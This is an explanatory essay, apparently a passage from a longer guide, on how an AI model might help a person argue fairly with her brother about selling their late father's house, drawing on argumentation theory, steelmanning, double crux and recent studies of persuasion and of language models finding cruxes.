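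### What if they share too little to argue?

Some disagreements may be too deep for argument to resolve. The philosopher Robert Fogelin made the best-known case for this in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985). He pointed out that people in an ordinary argument share background beliefs and preferences, as well as ways of settling differences. Two people who disagree about when a train leaves can check the timetable, because both accept that it settles the question.

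In Fogelin's account, a disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash of underlying principles. The people involved may be unbiased, consistent and precise, and no more stubborn or emotional than anyone else. They may also agree about a great deal. One of his examples is abortion, where people can accept the same biological facts and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus. Another is quotas to make up for past discrimination, where people may disagree about whether groups can have moral claims, or only individuals. He concluded that argument can't resolve such disagreements, because they undermine the conditions that make arguing possible. In his view, people may still change each other's minds by means other than giving reasons.

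Anna and Ben could have a disagreement like this. Suppose Ben promised their dying father he would keep the house. He thinks the promise still binds him, while Anna thinks nobody can owe anything to the dead. They could agree on every figure and still not resolve the dispute.

Andrew Lugg replied to Fogelin in 1986 that people often reach common ground by arguing, rather than needing it before they start. They can set the disputed principle aside and look for neutral ground. Anna might ask whether their father would have held Ben to the promise if he had known she couldn't afford a home. Ben could take that question seriously without giving up his view of promises.

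Dana Phillips argued in 2008 that people need to share a commitment to the procedures of argument, but not any beliefs about the subject. That commitment is harder to keep up when their beliefs are far apart. Her view only partly fits pragma-dialectics, because van Eemeren's starting points include facts and values as well as rules.

Richard Feldman suggested that two people can also resolve a disagreement rationally by both suspending judgment. That seems more helpful in philosophy than in a family. Anna and Ben might both become unsure about promises to the dead, but they would still have to decide what to do with the house.

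David Adams argued that people can't know their disagreement is deep until they have argued about it for some time, which is probably the most useful point for an assistant. A defender of Fogelin could reply that whenever argument succeeds, the disagreement was never deep. That protects Fogelin's conclusion but makes it little help in deciding when to stop. An assistant that has read one angry message should not announce that Anna and Ben have incompatible values.

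Even if argument failed, Ben could still buy Anna's half and keep his promise, while each still thought the other was wrong about the dead.

### What to decline in Anna's request

Nothing Anna has typed suggests that Ben is afraid of her or she of him, so there is little reason to refuse altogether. But suppose she also gives the assistant a list of things to put in the message:

| What Anna wants | What the assistant could do | Why |
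|---|---|---|
| The calculation about savings | Include it. | It is relevant, and the arithmetic is right. |
| "We both know it's just an investment." | Leave it out, or write "I see it as an investment." | Ben has never agreed to this. |
| "A letting agent told me nobody would rent it," when no agent did | Decline, and suggest asking an agent. | It is false, and Ben may rely on it. |
| "You only want the house because you can't get over Dad." | Leave it out, and suggest asking why the house matters to him. | It attacks his motives, which the assistant can't know. |
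| "The court will make you sell." | Write that she could ask a court to order a sale, if she is prepared to. | In England and Wales a co-owner can apply, but the court may refuse. |
| "Tell me he's being selfish." | Decline to judge, and say why. | It has heard only her side. |

The assistant should briefly tell Anna what it has changed and warn her how Ben might take the line about their father, which she can still put back in. It could also ask once whether she wants to sleep on the message. If she says no, it should give her the version without the false claims and the insult, and let her decide whether to send it.

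## Does making the best case for the other side help?

Anna could cut the insult and the false claims from her message and still not know why Ben wants to keep the house. The assistant could tell her the strongest case for his view. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies are less likely to even mention the other person's point of view.

### Steelmanning and its relatives

The word "steelmanning" is a play on "straw man", and people often confuse the practice with other ways of taking an opponent seriously. Suppose Ben has said only, "We can't just sell it. We grew up there."

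| Practice | What it involves | What Anna might do | Who can tell whether she succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of charity | Choosing the most reasonable reading of what someone said | Take Ben to mean that this house matters to him, not that nobody should ever sell a childhood home | Anyone who heard him |
| Rapoport's rules | Restating a view to its holder's satisfaction before criticising it | Describe his attachment to the house until he agrees that she has understood it | Ben |
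| Steelmanning | Building the best case for a view, with new arguments if necessary | Add that they could let the house now and sell it later, but could not buy it back | Anyone who can judge an argument |
| Playing devil's advocate | Arguing against a view in order to test it, whatever one believes | Attack her own plan to sell from every angle | Anyone who can judge an argument |
| Ideological Turing test | Arguing for a view so convincingly that others take you for a believer | Write a case for letting that Ben's friends can't tell from his own | People who hold the view |

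The University of Arizona's *Straw Man Arguments* defines the principle of charity as assuming the most reasonable and rational interpretation of someone's words. Charity therefore applies when those words are ambiguous, whereas a steelman can include arguments the person never thought of.

Rapoport's rules are named after Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who studied conflict. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's popular version, a critic first restates the other person's view so well that they wish they had put it that way. The critic next lists points of agreement and mentions anything learned from the other person, and only then starts to criticise.

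The economist Bryan Caplan (2011) proposed the ideological Turing test in reply to another economist, Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberals can simulate conservatives but conservatives can't simulate liberals. Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* includes Caplan's original set-up. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian among five real ones.

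Someone can do well at one of these and badly at another. An economist could use price forecasts and interest rates to build an excellent case for keeping the house, but Ben's friends would know at once that Ben hadn't written it.

### What can go wrong

A steelman may not be the other person's argument. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) points out that a straw man is wrong because it misrepresents someone, not because the argument it presents is weak, and an improved argument can misrepresent someone too. Suppose the assistant tells Anna that Ben wants to keep the house as a hedge against inflation. If Ben has never mentioned inflation, her careful reply about it may confuse him.

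In the LessWrong post *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger argues that steelmanning is a useful skill but should not be a standard part of most arguments. A commenter replied that it is most useful for taking an argument apart. If one philosophy paper criticises another, readers mainly want to know whether the conclusion is correct, so the critic should notice if a bad argument resembles a good one.

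Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on what Anna wants to find out. The best case for letting is useful for judging whether selling is a good idea, even if Ben has never thought of it. But if she wants to know why Ben won't sign, only his own reasons will help. The assistant can reduce confusion between that case and Ben's reasons by calling its argument "a case for letting the house" rather than "what Ben thinks."

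Improving an argument can also give a bad position more respect than it deserves. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call this "iron manning". In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), they accept that there are often good reasons to do it. People get closer to the truth by facing the strongest opposition, and a generous reading can win a hearing for people whom others tend to ignore. It can also help a student who has the beginnings of a good point. But they consider it a fallacy in roughly four situations:

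- The argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful even after the repair.
- The repair would take more time than people have, and they have more important things to discuss.
- Taking the speaker seriously would encourage more badly made arguments.
- The improved version makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

Their example of the last involves Eric Cantor, then a senior Republican in the US House of Representatives. Lesley Stahl asked him in a television interview how his party's opposition to all tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan having raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan ever had. A blogger then defended him by arguing that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency. That claim was easier to defend, but Cantor had not made it, and it made Stahl's accurate question look ignorant.

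An assistant could do the same to Anna. Suppose she correctly complains that Ben refuses to discuss selling, and the assistant replies that he may prefer to wait for a better market. The assistant has invented a reasonable position for Ben, which makes her complaint look unfair. The mistake would be far worse if she were describing threats. Aikin and Casey's later version of the paper, *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), uses the difference between proper and improper iron manning to mark the limits of open-mindedness.

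Finally, Anna might use Ben's best case to prepare a better attack. Public-speaking courses teach this. Macmillan's *Refutational Organizational Pattern*, from a textbook, recommends picking the other side's strongest points and then disproving them. This is fine in a critical discussion, where people are supposed to answer each other's best objections, and Ben would rather she answered his real argument than a silly one.

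But rehearsing the answers may make her harder to persuade. Psychologists have long used "inoculation" messages, which present an opposing claim and refute it in detail, to help people resist that claim later. In *Argument refutation training as explanation for the mechanism of resistance* (2025), people trained in refutation resisted persuasion more than people who read a standard inoculation message, and were more confident that they could refute future attacks. If the assistant gave Anna a list of Ben's points with a rebuttal under each, it might make her resist her brother's arguments even where he is right.

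### Should Anna's message include Ben's case?

So far the steelman has been for Anna to read, but she could also include it in her message to Ben. This would make the message two-sided, meaning that it mentions arguments against her position as well as for it. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for a position. Researchers have studied two-sided messages for decades.

O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, asked whether following rules like those of pragma-dialectics makes people less persuasive. He took the duty to defend a standpoint to include answering objections to it. In 42 studies, messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were slightly more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. If half of all readers were persuaded, that would mean about 54% of those who read the two-sided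 message and 46% of those who read the one-sided message. In 65 other comparisons, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them were slightly less persuasive than one-sided messages (−0.05).

These averages are a poor guide to the effect of any one message. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) pooled all 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, and found an average difference of almost exactly zero. It estimated that the correlation in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.28 and 0.27. Some of that spread presumably comes from mixing messages that answered the objections with messages that didn't. Still, Anna shouldn't expect to win Ben over just by mentioning his side, and she has little reason to fear that being fair to him will make her much less persuasive.

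Ben's attachment to the house may affect how much a two-sided message helps. Xu and Petty found that the more people's attitudes rested on moral grounds, the more a two-sided message helped to open them to a contrary position (*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes*, 2021). In three further studies with 963 people, they found a similar pattern for other strongly held attitudes (*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes*, 2022). Emma Young, who described the earlier work for the British Psychological Society, concluded that people should show clear respect for the reasons behind the other view while arguing for their own. If Ben feels that selling would betray their father, the most one message can achieve may be to make him more open to the idea, even if he doesn't accept it.

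The remaining question is how Ben's case might help Anna. She could read it, or the assistant could ask her to make it herself.

### Hearing the other side or arguing for it

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, compared the two in a preregistered experiment with 527 Republicans and Democrats in the United States. Of these, 469 had a written conversation with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, typically for about 16 minutes, on a subject such as postal voting or oil drilling. Some defended their own view while the chatbot argued against it, and others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it. The remaining 58 wrote an essay alone, for or against their own view.

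The researchers also varied the chatbot's style. It either debated to win, with openings such as "No offense, but...", or looked for common ground in a discussion, with openings such as "Help me see what I'm missing...". Some participants could also earn a £1 bonus, which did not reduce polarization.

The main outcome was the gap between people's opinions of those who agreed with them about the issue and those who disagreed. This is a form of affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people regard their own political side and the other side. The table gives differences in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

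| Comparison | Reduction in affective polarization | Opinion moved towards the other side | Understanding of the other side during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending their own view to the chatbot, rather than the opposite view | 0.21 more | 0.20 more | Somewhat higher, but could be chance |
| Defending their own view to the chatbot, rather than in an essay | 0.33 more, but could be chance | 0.43 more | 0.74 higher |
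| Defending the opposite view to the chatbot, rather than in an essay | No detectable difference | No detectable difference | 0.53 lower |

People who defended their own view and heard the chatbot's objections softened more than those who argued against themselves. The researchers had expected the opposite, which is what had happened with students in classroom debates. The difference of 0.21 is small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who had defended their own view would have softened more about 56% of the time.

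Whether the chatbot discussed or debated made no detectable difference to people defending their own view. People arguing against their own view did better in a discussion than in a debate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on measures of affective polarization, understanding of the other side and support for democratic norms.

In one unfavourable result, support for democratic norms among people defending their own view fell by 0.35 standard deviations in the chatbot group relative to the essay group. This is weak evidence of harm because the essay group was tiny and the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Also, 44% of answers before the task were already at the top of the scale, so scores had more room to fall than to rise. People who defended their own view in both sessions showed no detectable change over the whole study. Still, the result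 is a reminder that people can feel warmer towards their opponents without becoming more committed to treating them fairly.

The small essay group also limits what the study can show about AI. The essay writers had no partner, so any advantage of the chatbot could have come from having a conversation, not from talking to an AI in particular. The comparisons between the chatbot groups are more reliable, though 17% of the people told to argue against their own view didn't do so, which probably made that task look less effective than it is.

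Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) tried something similar without a chatbot opponent in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*. They had 203 people, mostly students, at an American university argue about subjects such as abortion and aid to Ukraine. Some prepared for 25 minutes and then debated another participant in an anonymous chat for 25 more, while others only wrote. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to defend the view they opposed. Fellow participants judged who had the better argument and who was pretending, and people earned a bonus only if they seemed both persuasive and sincere.

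The table shows each group's change from its own starting point, in standard deviations, right after the task and two to six weeks later. Warmth is how people felt towards the side of the issue they liked less.

| Task | People (at follow-up) | Warmth, right after | Warmth, at follow-up | Position, right after | Position, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debated for the other side | 75 (46) | +0.26 | +0.37 | +0.61 | +0.50 |
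| Wrote for the other side | 25 (13) | +0.45 | −0.15 | +0.91 | +0.73 |
| Debated for their own side | 76 (45) | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.19 | +0.29 |
| Wrote for their own side | 27 (14) | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.13 | −0.05 |

Gamba and colleagues conclude that writing for the other side works quickly, while debating for it has a more lasting effect on how people feel about opponents. The results in the table fit this conclusion, but only 13 people who wrote for the other side answered the follow-up survey, and their true change in warmth could have been anywhere from −0.60 to +0.30. The researchers also ran the debates before the writing sessions, so the two groups could have differed for other reasons.

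Debating for the other side also did not make people feel detectably warmer than debating for their own side did, either immediately or later. There is better evidence that arguing for the other side changes opinions. Immediately afterwards, people who had argued for the other side had changed their opinions more than people who had argued for their own, whether they debated or wrote. By the follow-up, this difference was detectable only among those who wrote.

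People whom the judges found persuasive or sincere did not change more than the rest, so Anna might benefit from trying to make Ben's case even if she did it badly. But she might refuse, since only 20% to 36% of participants, depending on the task, said they would probably do it again without pay.

### Why the two might work differently

People who hear a good case for the other side can quickly understand its reasons without having to come up with them. They may also find their opponents less foolish than they had assumed. Zhu and colleagues estimated that only 15% of the advantage of defending one's own view was consistent with people changing their opinion on the issue and then warming to the other side. The rest may have come from corrected stereotypes or how the conversation went.

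People who make the other side's case themselves have to look for reasons they can believe, at least for the moment. Psychologists call the result self-persuasion, and earlier research suggests it can last longer than persuasion by someone else. But making the case oneself is harder and less comfortable, and its advantage shrinks as the arguments get harder to think of.

In both experiments, people who argued for the other side in a conversation faced another difficulty, because their partner was defending the view these people really held. Zhu and colleagues suspect that hearing a fluent chatbot support their real opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it. This would explain why they understood the other side less well than people who had argued for it alone in an essay.

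The effect of arguing against oneself may also be delayed. In the two weeks between sessions, people who had argued against their own view with the chatbot became slightly more inclined to see things from other people's point of view in general, by 0.17 standard deviations. Perhaps they forgot the chatbot's arguments sooner than their own. But a third of participants didn't return for the second session, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. The immediate benefit of hearing the other side had disappeared by the second session, when the researchers asked about a different issue.

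This suggests that the assistant should present Ben's case to Anna first, since that is easier and has better evidence of an immediate effect. If she is willing, it could then ask her to put the case in her own words. It should not argue for selling while she does this, because she already believes in selling and would welcome the support. Neither study tested this sequence, and both were about political opponents rather than siblings.

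### Ben's best case, and what to ask first

A reader commenting on *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reply to Bensinger, asked how anyone could steelman ideas they don't understand. The assistant has this problem with Ben, since it has heard only Anna's side. Before making his case, it should ask her a few things:

- What exactly did Ben say, and can she quote or paste it?
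- How long does he want to let the house for?
- How did he respond when she mentioned the deposit or the savings rate?
- Has he offered anything that she turned down?

Her answers could change the case completely:

| If Anna reports that Ben... | His best case is probably about... |
|---|---|
| wants to let it for two years and then decide | keeping their options open |
| promised their father that he would keep it | whether the promise still binds him, and the rate of return hardly matters |
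| thinks that prices are about to rise | the evidence for that, which the assistant can help her check |
| has never given a reason | something that the assistant doesn't know and shouldn't invent |

Suppose she says that he mentioned two years. The assistant might then write:

> Going by what you've told me, the best case for letting may be that you can change your minds later. You could let the house for two years and then sell it, but if you sell now you probably can't buy it back. On your figures, letting would bring in about £7,000 less than savings over the two years, or £3,500 less for each of you. A rise in the house's value of about 1.2% a year would make up the difference. The house also matters to Ben in a way that money in an account doesn't. I don't know whether he would make the case this way, and it doesn't solve the problem of your deposit.

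This version concedes the weakest point in Ben's case, because Anna would spot it immediately and might dismiss the rest. It also leaves out any rebuttal so that she has a chance to think about his case first. She can ask for one afterward if she wants it.

She can then follow the first of Rapoport's rules and check with Ben whether the assistant got his view right. She might write, "I think you'd like to let it for a couple of years because once we sell, it's gone for good. Is that it, or is it something else?" Ben may say it's something else. Perhaps he can't face clearing out their father's room, and two years was the first number that came into his head.

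## Can an assistant find what a disagreement turns on?

Suppose Ben does tell Anna that he can't face clearing out their father's room. She now knows one of his reasons, but not whether he would agree to sell if she offered to clear the room herself. To find out, she needs to know his cruxes, the beliefs that, if changed, would also change his mind about selling.

### How double crux works

The best-known method for finding cruxes is double crux, which comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for another claim, B, that meets two conditions:

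- They disagree about B as well.
- B is a crux for both of them. The person who believes A would give it up if B turned out to be false, and the person who rejects A would accept it if B turned out to be true.

In CFAR's example, A is the claim that middle schools should require uniforms. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes.

If B is a crux for both people, they agree that A is true if and only if B is. They still disagree about B, but it should be easier to check than A. For example, a survey of students could help show whether uniforms hide differences in wealth, though it can't establish what schools should do. If B is still too vague to check, they look for another claim that B depends on.

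In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien counts the method as a success when both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the original claim, A. In the terms of critical discussion, they have agreed on a new starting point, and because they did so before looking at the evidence, it is harder for either of them to change the standard afterwards.

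Sabien observes that people who argue to win hide what their own view depends on while guessing what their opponent's depends on. They can waste a lot of time attacking points that wouldn't change anyone's mind. The ten rules of critical discussion don't prevent this, since they require Anna to answer Ben's objections but not to tell him which one would change her mind, something she would do in double crux.

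That takes a good deal of trust. CFAR lists four prerequisites: people should be able to think that they might be wrong, assume good faith, believe that the question has an answer, and be curious about the answer or about each other. The method itself has five steps:

1. **Find a disagreement.** It can be one of degree, as when one person is 60% sure of something and the other is 90% sure.
2. **Make it specific.** Anna and Ben could discuss whether to sell by next summer rather than whether selling is "better".
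3. **Look for cruxes.** It helps if they each write their own list first, so that neither simply adopts the other's reasons.
4. **Check them.** They each imagine learning that B is true, then that it is false, and notice whether they would really change their minds.
5. **Repeat** with whatever they still disagree about.

### When only one person knows the method

CFAR distinguishes a strong version of double crux, which both people have agreed to use, from a weak version, in which one person tries to improve the conversation alone. An assistant that Anna has consulted privately can usually offer only the weak version.

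If Ben is already angry, a request to discuss his underlying reasons may sound like a trap. It could be one, since an assistant that learned his cruxes could help Anna attack him exactly there. CFAR's advice is to ask what the other person can see that you can't, and to mean it. It also recommends going first by saying what would change your own mind. Anna might write:

> I'd be willing to let the house if I could get my deposit some other way. Is there anything that would make you willing to sell?

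This is risky for Anna because, if Ben thinks they are bargaining, he will learn from her message how badly she needs the money. The assistant should point this out before she sends it. Sabien also accepts that double crux is sometimes unsuitable, for instance when people are short of time or on bad terms. Many people who ask an assistant for help in a dispute will be short of time and on bad terms with the other person.

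### Is the price of the house a crux?

With savings earning £13,500 a year against £10,000 from letting, letting comes out ahead only if the house gains more than the missing £3,500 a year. As a share of its value, that is:

£3,500 ÷ £300,000 ≈ 1.2% a year

This ignores tax and selling costs, and it depends on the other figures. Even if the price stayed flat, letting would earn more than selling if the rent after costs rose above £13,500 or savings rates fell below about 3.3%. The break-even point also depends slightly on the length of time. Over ten years, it would be about 1.35% a year if they put the rent into savings and left all the interest to build up at 4.5%.

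A possible double crux is therefore the claim that the house will gain less than 1.2% a year over the next two years. Suppose Anna believes this and Ben doesn't. The assistant could suggest one question for each of them:

- **For Anna:** If you knew that the house would gain 3% a year, would you be willing to let it?
- **For Ben:** If you knew that its price would stay flat, would you be willing to sell?

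Letting would make £5,500 a year more than savings if the price rose 3% a year, and £3,500 less if the price stayed flat. If money is what matters to them, these answers should be easy.

| Anna's answer | Ben's answer | The price is a crux for... | What they could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, she would let it | Yes, he would sell | both | Look at local prices and forecasts together |
| Yes, she would let it | No, he would keep it anyway | Anna only | Ask Ben what would change his mind, since evidence about prices won't |
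| No, she would sell anyway | Yes, he would sell | Ben only | Show Ben the evidence about prices |
| No, she would sell anyway | No, he would keep it anyway | neither | Stop arguing about prices |

Given Anna's deposit and Ben's attachment to the house, the last row seems the most likely.

Anna's real crux may be that selling is the only way to get a deposit. Knowing this is useful even if Ben doesn't dispute it. If she needs £40,000, they could apply for a mortgage of that size on the house. At 5%, the interest would take £2,000 a year out of the £10,000 rent. If a lender agreed and Anna was happy with the arrangement, she would no longer need to sell, even though they had never found a double crux.

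The assistant can also check a supposed crux by asking Anna how confident she is in it and in her conclusion. Suppose she is 90% sure that they should sell, but only 60% sure that the house will gain less than 1.2% a year. If the price were a crux in the strict sense, she would reject selling if she were wrong about prices, so she could be at most 60% sure about selling. Even if being wrong about prices would only leave her undecided, at 50%, she could be at most 80% sure (0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50%). Either she is overconfident or she has another reason to sell, and the assistant should ask her which.

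### When the crux is a value or a feeling

CFAR advises people to talk about what they could observe rather than how things feel or what is good or bad. One objection is that a feeling is often the real reason for a view, and the argument comes later. Ben might talk about rents because that sounds more sensible than grief. An assistant that looked only for checkable claims would then help him avoid talking about his grief.

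But people can discuss the causes of their feelings. Someone who says that uniforms make students feel better about themselves may be remembering how other children mocked their clothes. That memory would explain the view and raise the question of how common the experience is. Similarly, Anna can ask Ben whether it would help if she cleared their father's room, which is a question for him rather than a letting agent.

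Values are harder to find, partly because people often leave them unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI, and had two people check the results for 30 speakers. Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% depended on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual claims and forecasts, but left 42.5% of their value judgments and 39.7% of their definitions unstated. These percentages are approximate because the models had to infer what was missing. If Anna and Ben are like the podcast guests, they will write much more about rents than about why the house matters.

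Koçak and colleagues distinguish five kinds of premise, because people need different ways of dealing with each. For Anna and Ben, that might look like this:

| Kind of premise | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | What rent similar houses fetch | Asking a letting agent |
| Forecast | Whether the house will gain 1.2% a year | Price records and forecasts, or waiting to see |
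| Cause | Whether having tenants would make it harder to sell later | Asking people who have sold a house with tenants in it |
| Definition | What Ben means by keeping it "for now" | Agreeing on a number of months |
| Value | Whether keeping the family home matters more than Anna's deposit | Bargaining, for example over a price for Anna's half |

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype in which a chatbot argues from values opposed to the user's. The chatbot's instructions include working out whether the positions differ over cause and effect or over which moral commitments should come first. If they differ over moral commitments, the user may have reached what Fogelin calls a deep disagreement, and more facts are unlikely to help.

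### When no single reason decides the matter

People often hold a view for several reasons, none of which is decisive. Ben might want to keep the house because he is attached to it, expects prices to rise, likes the idea of a regular income and dreads the work of selling. If he would change his mind only after giving up two or three of these reasons, none of them is a crux. He and Anna are even less likely to share a crux than he is to have one.

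CFAR acknowledges that a disagreement may not turn on a single crux. If two people each have eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to change their mind, it suggests that they say so and carry on as best they can. Critics reply that the idea of a crux then adds little, and that good philosophers already use a better method, in which neither person expects one point to settle everything. Each person names the considerations that weigh most with them. They start with the one where discussion is most likely to change someone's confidence, and move on when they stop making progress.

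Defenders of double crux answer that a single fact can undermine many reasons at once. If a surveyor found that the house was sinking, Ben could lose hope of both a regular income and a higher price. They also point out that "What would change your mind?" is easier to remember in an argument than a procedure for ranking considerations.

Some people's views depend on a single crux, and others rest on several partial reasons. An assistant doesn't have to assume either about Anna. It can ask her which of her reasons matters most and how much her view would change without it. Asking this works in both cases.

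### Does looking for cruxes help people?

There is little evidence from people. Sabien describes double crux as based on informal theories and writes that it "has yet to receive formal study." The most direct figures come from workshops where people learned the method, paired off and tried it for about 20 minutes. Of 124 people who filled in a form afterwards, 49% said they had found a double crux. On average, they rated the value of the conversation at 7.82 out of 10.

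These people had chosen to attend a workshop on reasoning, and nobody compared them with pairs who had just talked. People who found a double crux rated their conversations 8.08 on average, compared with 7.56 for those who didn't. That difference is small if finding the crux is what makes the method valuable. It fits a third objection, that double crux helps mainly by giving people a goal other than winning. That would still be a benefit, but simpler advice might provide it too.

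*Testing the efficacy of disagreement resolution techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes an experiment that could settle this, but reports no results. Pairs who disagree about a factual question would learn double crux, receive general advice about cooperating and asking questions, or get no advice. The experimenter would then measure how far each person had moved towards the right answer. For example, going from 20% to 50% confidence in it, or from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, would be a gain of two bits of evidence. The experimenter would separately measure whether each pair's views had converged, since two people can agree on a wrong answer.

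One attempt to use cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds, produced little agreement. Twenty-two forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger from AI spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for cruxes that would be answered by 2030. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants gave reasons for their changes other than the arguments they had heard. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, but they expected one of the best cruxes they had found to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

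Perhaps they would have moved further if they could have checked the answers immediately. Scientists can sometimes do this in adversarial collaborations, where researchers with opposing theories design a test together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked whether this had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% of respondents reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. They seldom abandoned their original theory.

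Language models have already helped with one such collaboration, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The dispute was about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models organised the competing claims, which helped identify the central disagreements, and suggested experiments that the researchers refined. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses. This is about as close as anyone has come to having an assistant find a double crux in a real dispute. But the study had no comparison group, so the experiments might have had the same effect without AI. Unlike Ben, the scientists had also all agreed to take part.

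### How well do models find cruxes?

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models look for a crux, the point their disagreement depends on, instead of debating. Outside such work on overseeing AI systems, the most direct tests of crux-finding use forecasts.

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The price of a bet shows roughly how likely bettors think the event is. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a crux, a yes-or-no question whose answer would become known within a particular 30-day period. The researchers then compared the average price in the 24 hours before the answer with the average in the 24 hours after it, and rated the crux higher the more the price moved.

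They measured the movement in bits. If *p* is the forecast before the answer and *q* the forecast after it, the score is:

*q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

A move from 50% to 60%, for example, scores about 0.029 bits. The table converts the average scores into a move from 50%.

| Crux | Average score (bits) | Equivalent to a move from 50% to about... |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.016 | 57% |
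| Answer arriving at a random time | 0.007 | 55% |
| Best possible time, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 | 71% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (0.014) and GPT-5.4 (0.013) also did significantly better than random timing, but the other five models did not. No model could be expected to reach the hindsight score, because some large price movements come from surprises or noise. Even so, the best model's lead over random timing was small.

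Small differences in wording could greatly change a crux's score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one Polymarket question was whether any of them would be returned by the end of the year. The crux from Claude Opus 4.6 was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the one from DeepSeek-V3.1 was whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged. The forecast moved when the police arrested two people, and the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when they were not much of a surprise, and the second crux scored 0.002 bits. For the same reason, Anna and Ben would learn more by asking whether their house will gain 1.2% a year than by asking whether the housing market is healthy.

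Scores correlated strongly with the models' general ability (0.90), so newer models probably do better. The cruxes also made other models' forecasts somewhat more accurate. When Dai and colleagues gave those models Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes along with the answers, their average squared error fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify what their own conclusions depend on. Models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 other events, such as whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, and made each forecast many times. A crux was a question on which forecasts of the same event disagreed and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. The researchers looked for cruxes in three ways: by asking a model to name them in advance, by extracting them from one finished forecast, and by comparing many forecasts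 in pairs.

They treated the cruxes from many forecasts as the standard and checked how well the other two lists matched it. To do this, they grouped cruxes that amounted to the same question and counted the groups that contained cruxes from both lists. They then shuffled the cruxes between the lists to see how much overlap would occur by chance.

| Cruxes compared with those from many forecasts | Basketball: overlap (by chance) | Other events: overlap (by chance) |
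|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | 13.4% (39.2%) | 39.9% (70.9%) |
| Taken from one forecast | 18.8% (25.1%) | 48.5% (44.0%) |

An overlap below chance means that the two lists tended to cover different things. For instance, before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, a model named free throws as a possible crux, but its forecasts differed on, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Cruxes from a single forecast matched better, but in basketball they still missed most of the cruxes that many forecasts revealed.

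Some of the mismatch has other explanations. For the 15 events, the model naming cruxes in advance had not seen the web searches behind the forecasts. But in the basketball test it had all the same reports and still did badly. Most of the models were also small, and the comparison weighted trivial and decisive cruxes equally.

Comparing many of a model's answers can reveal only the points on which they vary. If every answer shared Anna and Ben's unquestioned assumption that house prices double every ten years, the comparison would not identify it as a crux.

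These results still suggest that an assistant would do better to write several independent answers about whether to sell the house and compare them than to list Anna's likely cruxes straight away. If half the answers assumed that she needs the money this year and the other half didn't, the assistant should ask her whether she does. This takes more computing, but it seems worth it for a £300,000 house.

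### From forecasts to people

None of this shows that a model can find the cruxes in a family dispute. In CruxBench, a crux is whatever moves a betting market, and for Reber and colleagues it is whatever a model's own answers disagree about. A model could do very well on both tests and still not know that Ben can't face clearing out a room, because he has probably never written it down and no news article will mention it. Reber and colleagues say they would need a study with people to show whether their cruxes help anyone make better forecasts, and forecasting is still simpler than settling a dispute.

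The podcast study comes closer, because it compares arguments that real people made. It found that views that sound opposed are often compatible. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and had the models judge whether one person could hold both. The models judged the conclusions incompatible in 82% of pairs about AI's threat to human existence, but in only 37% of pairs about jobs and 26% of pairs about human relationships.

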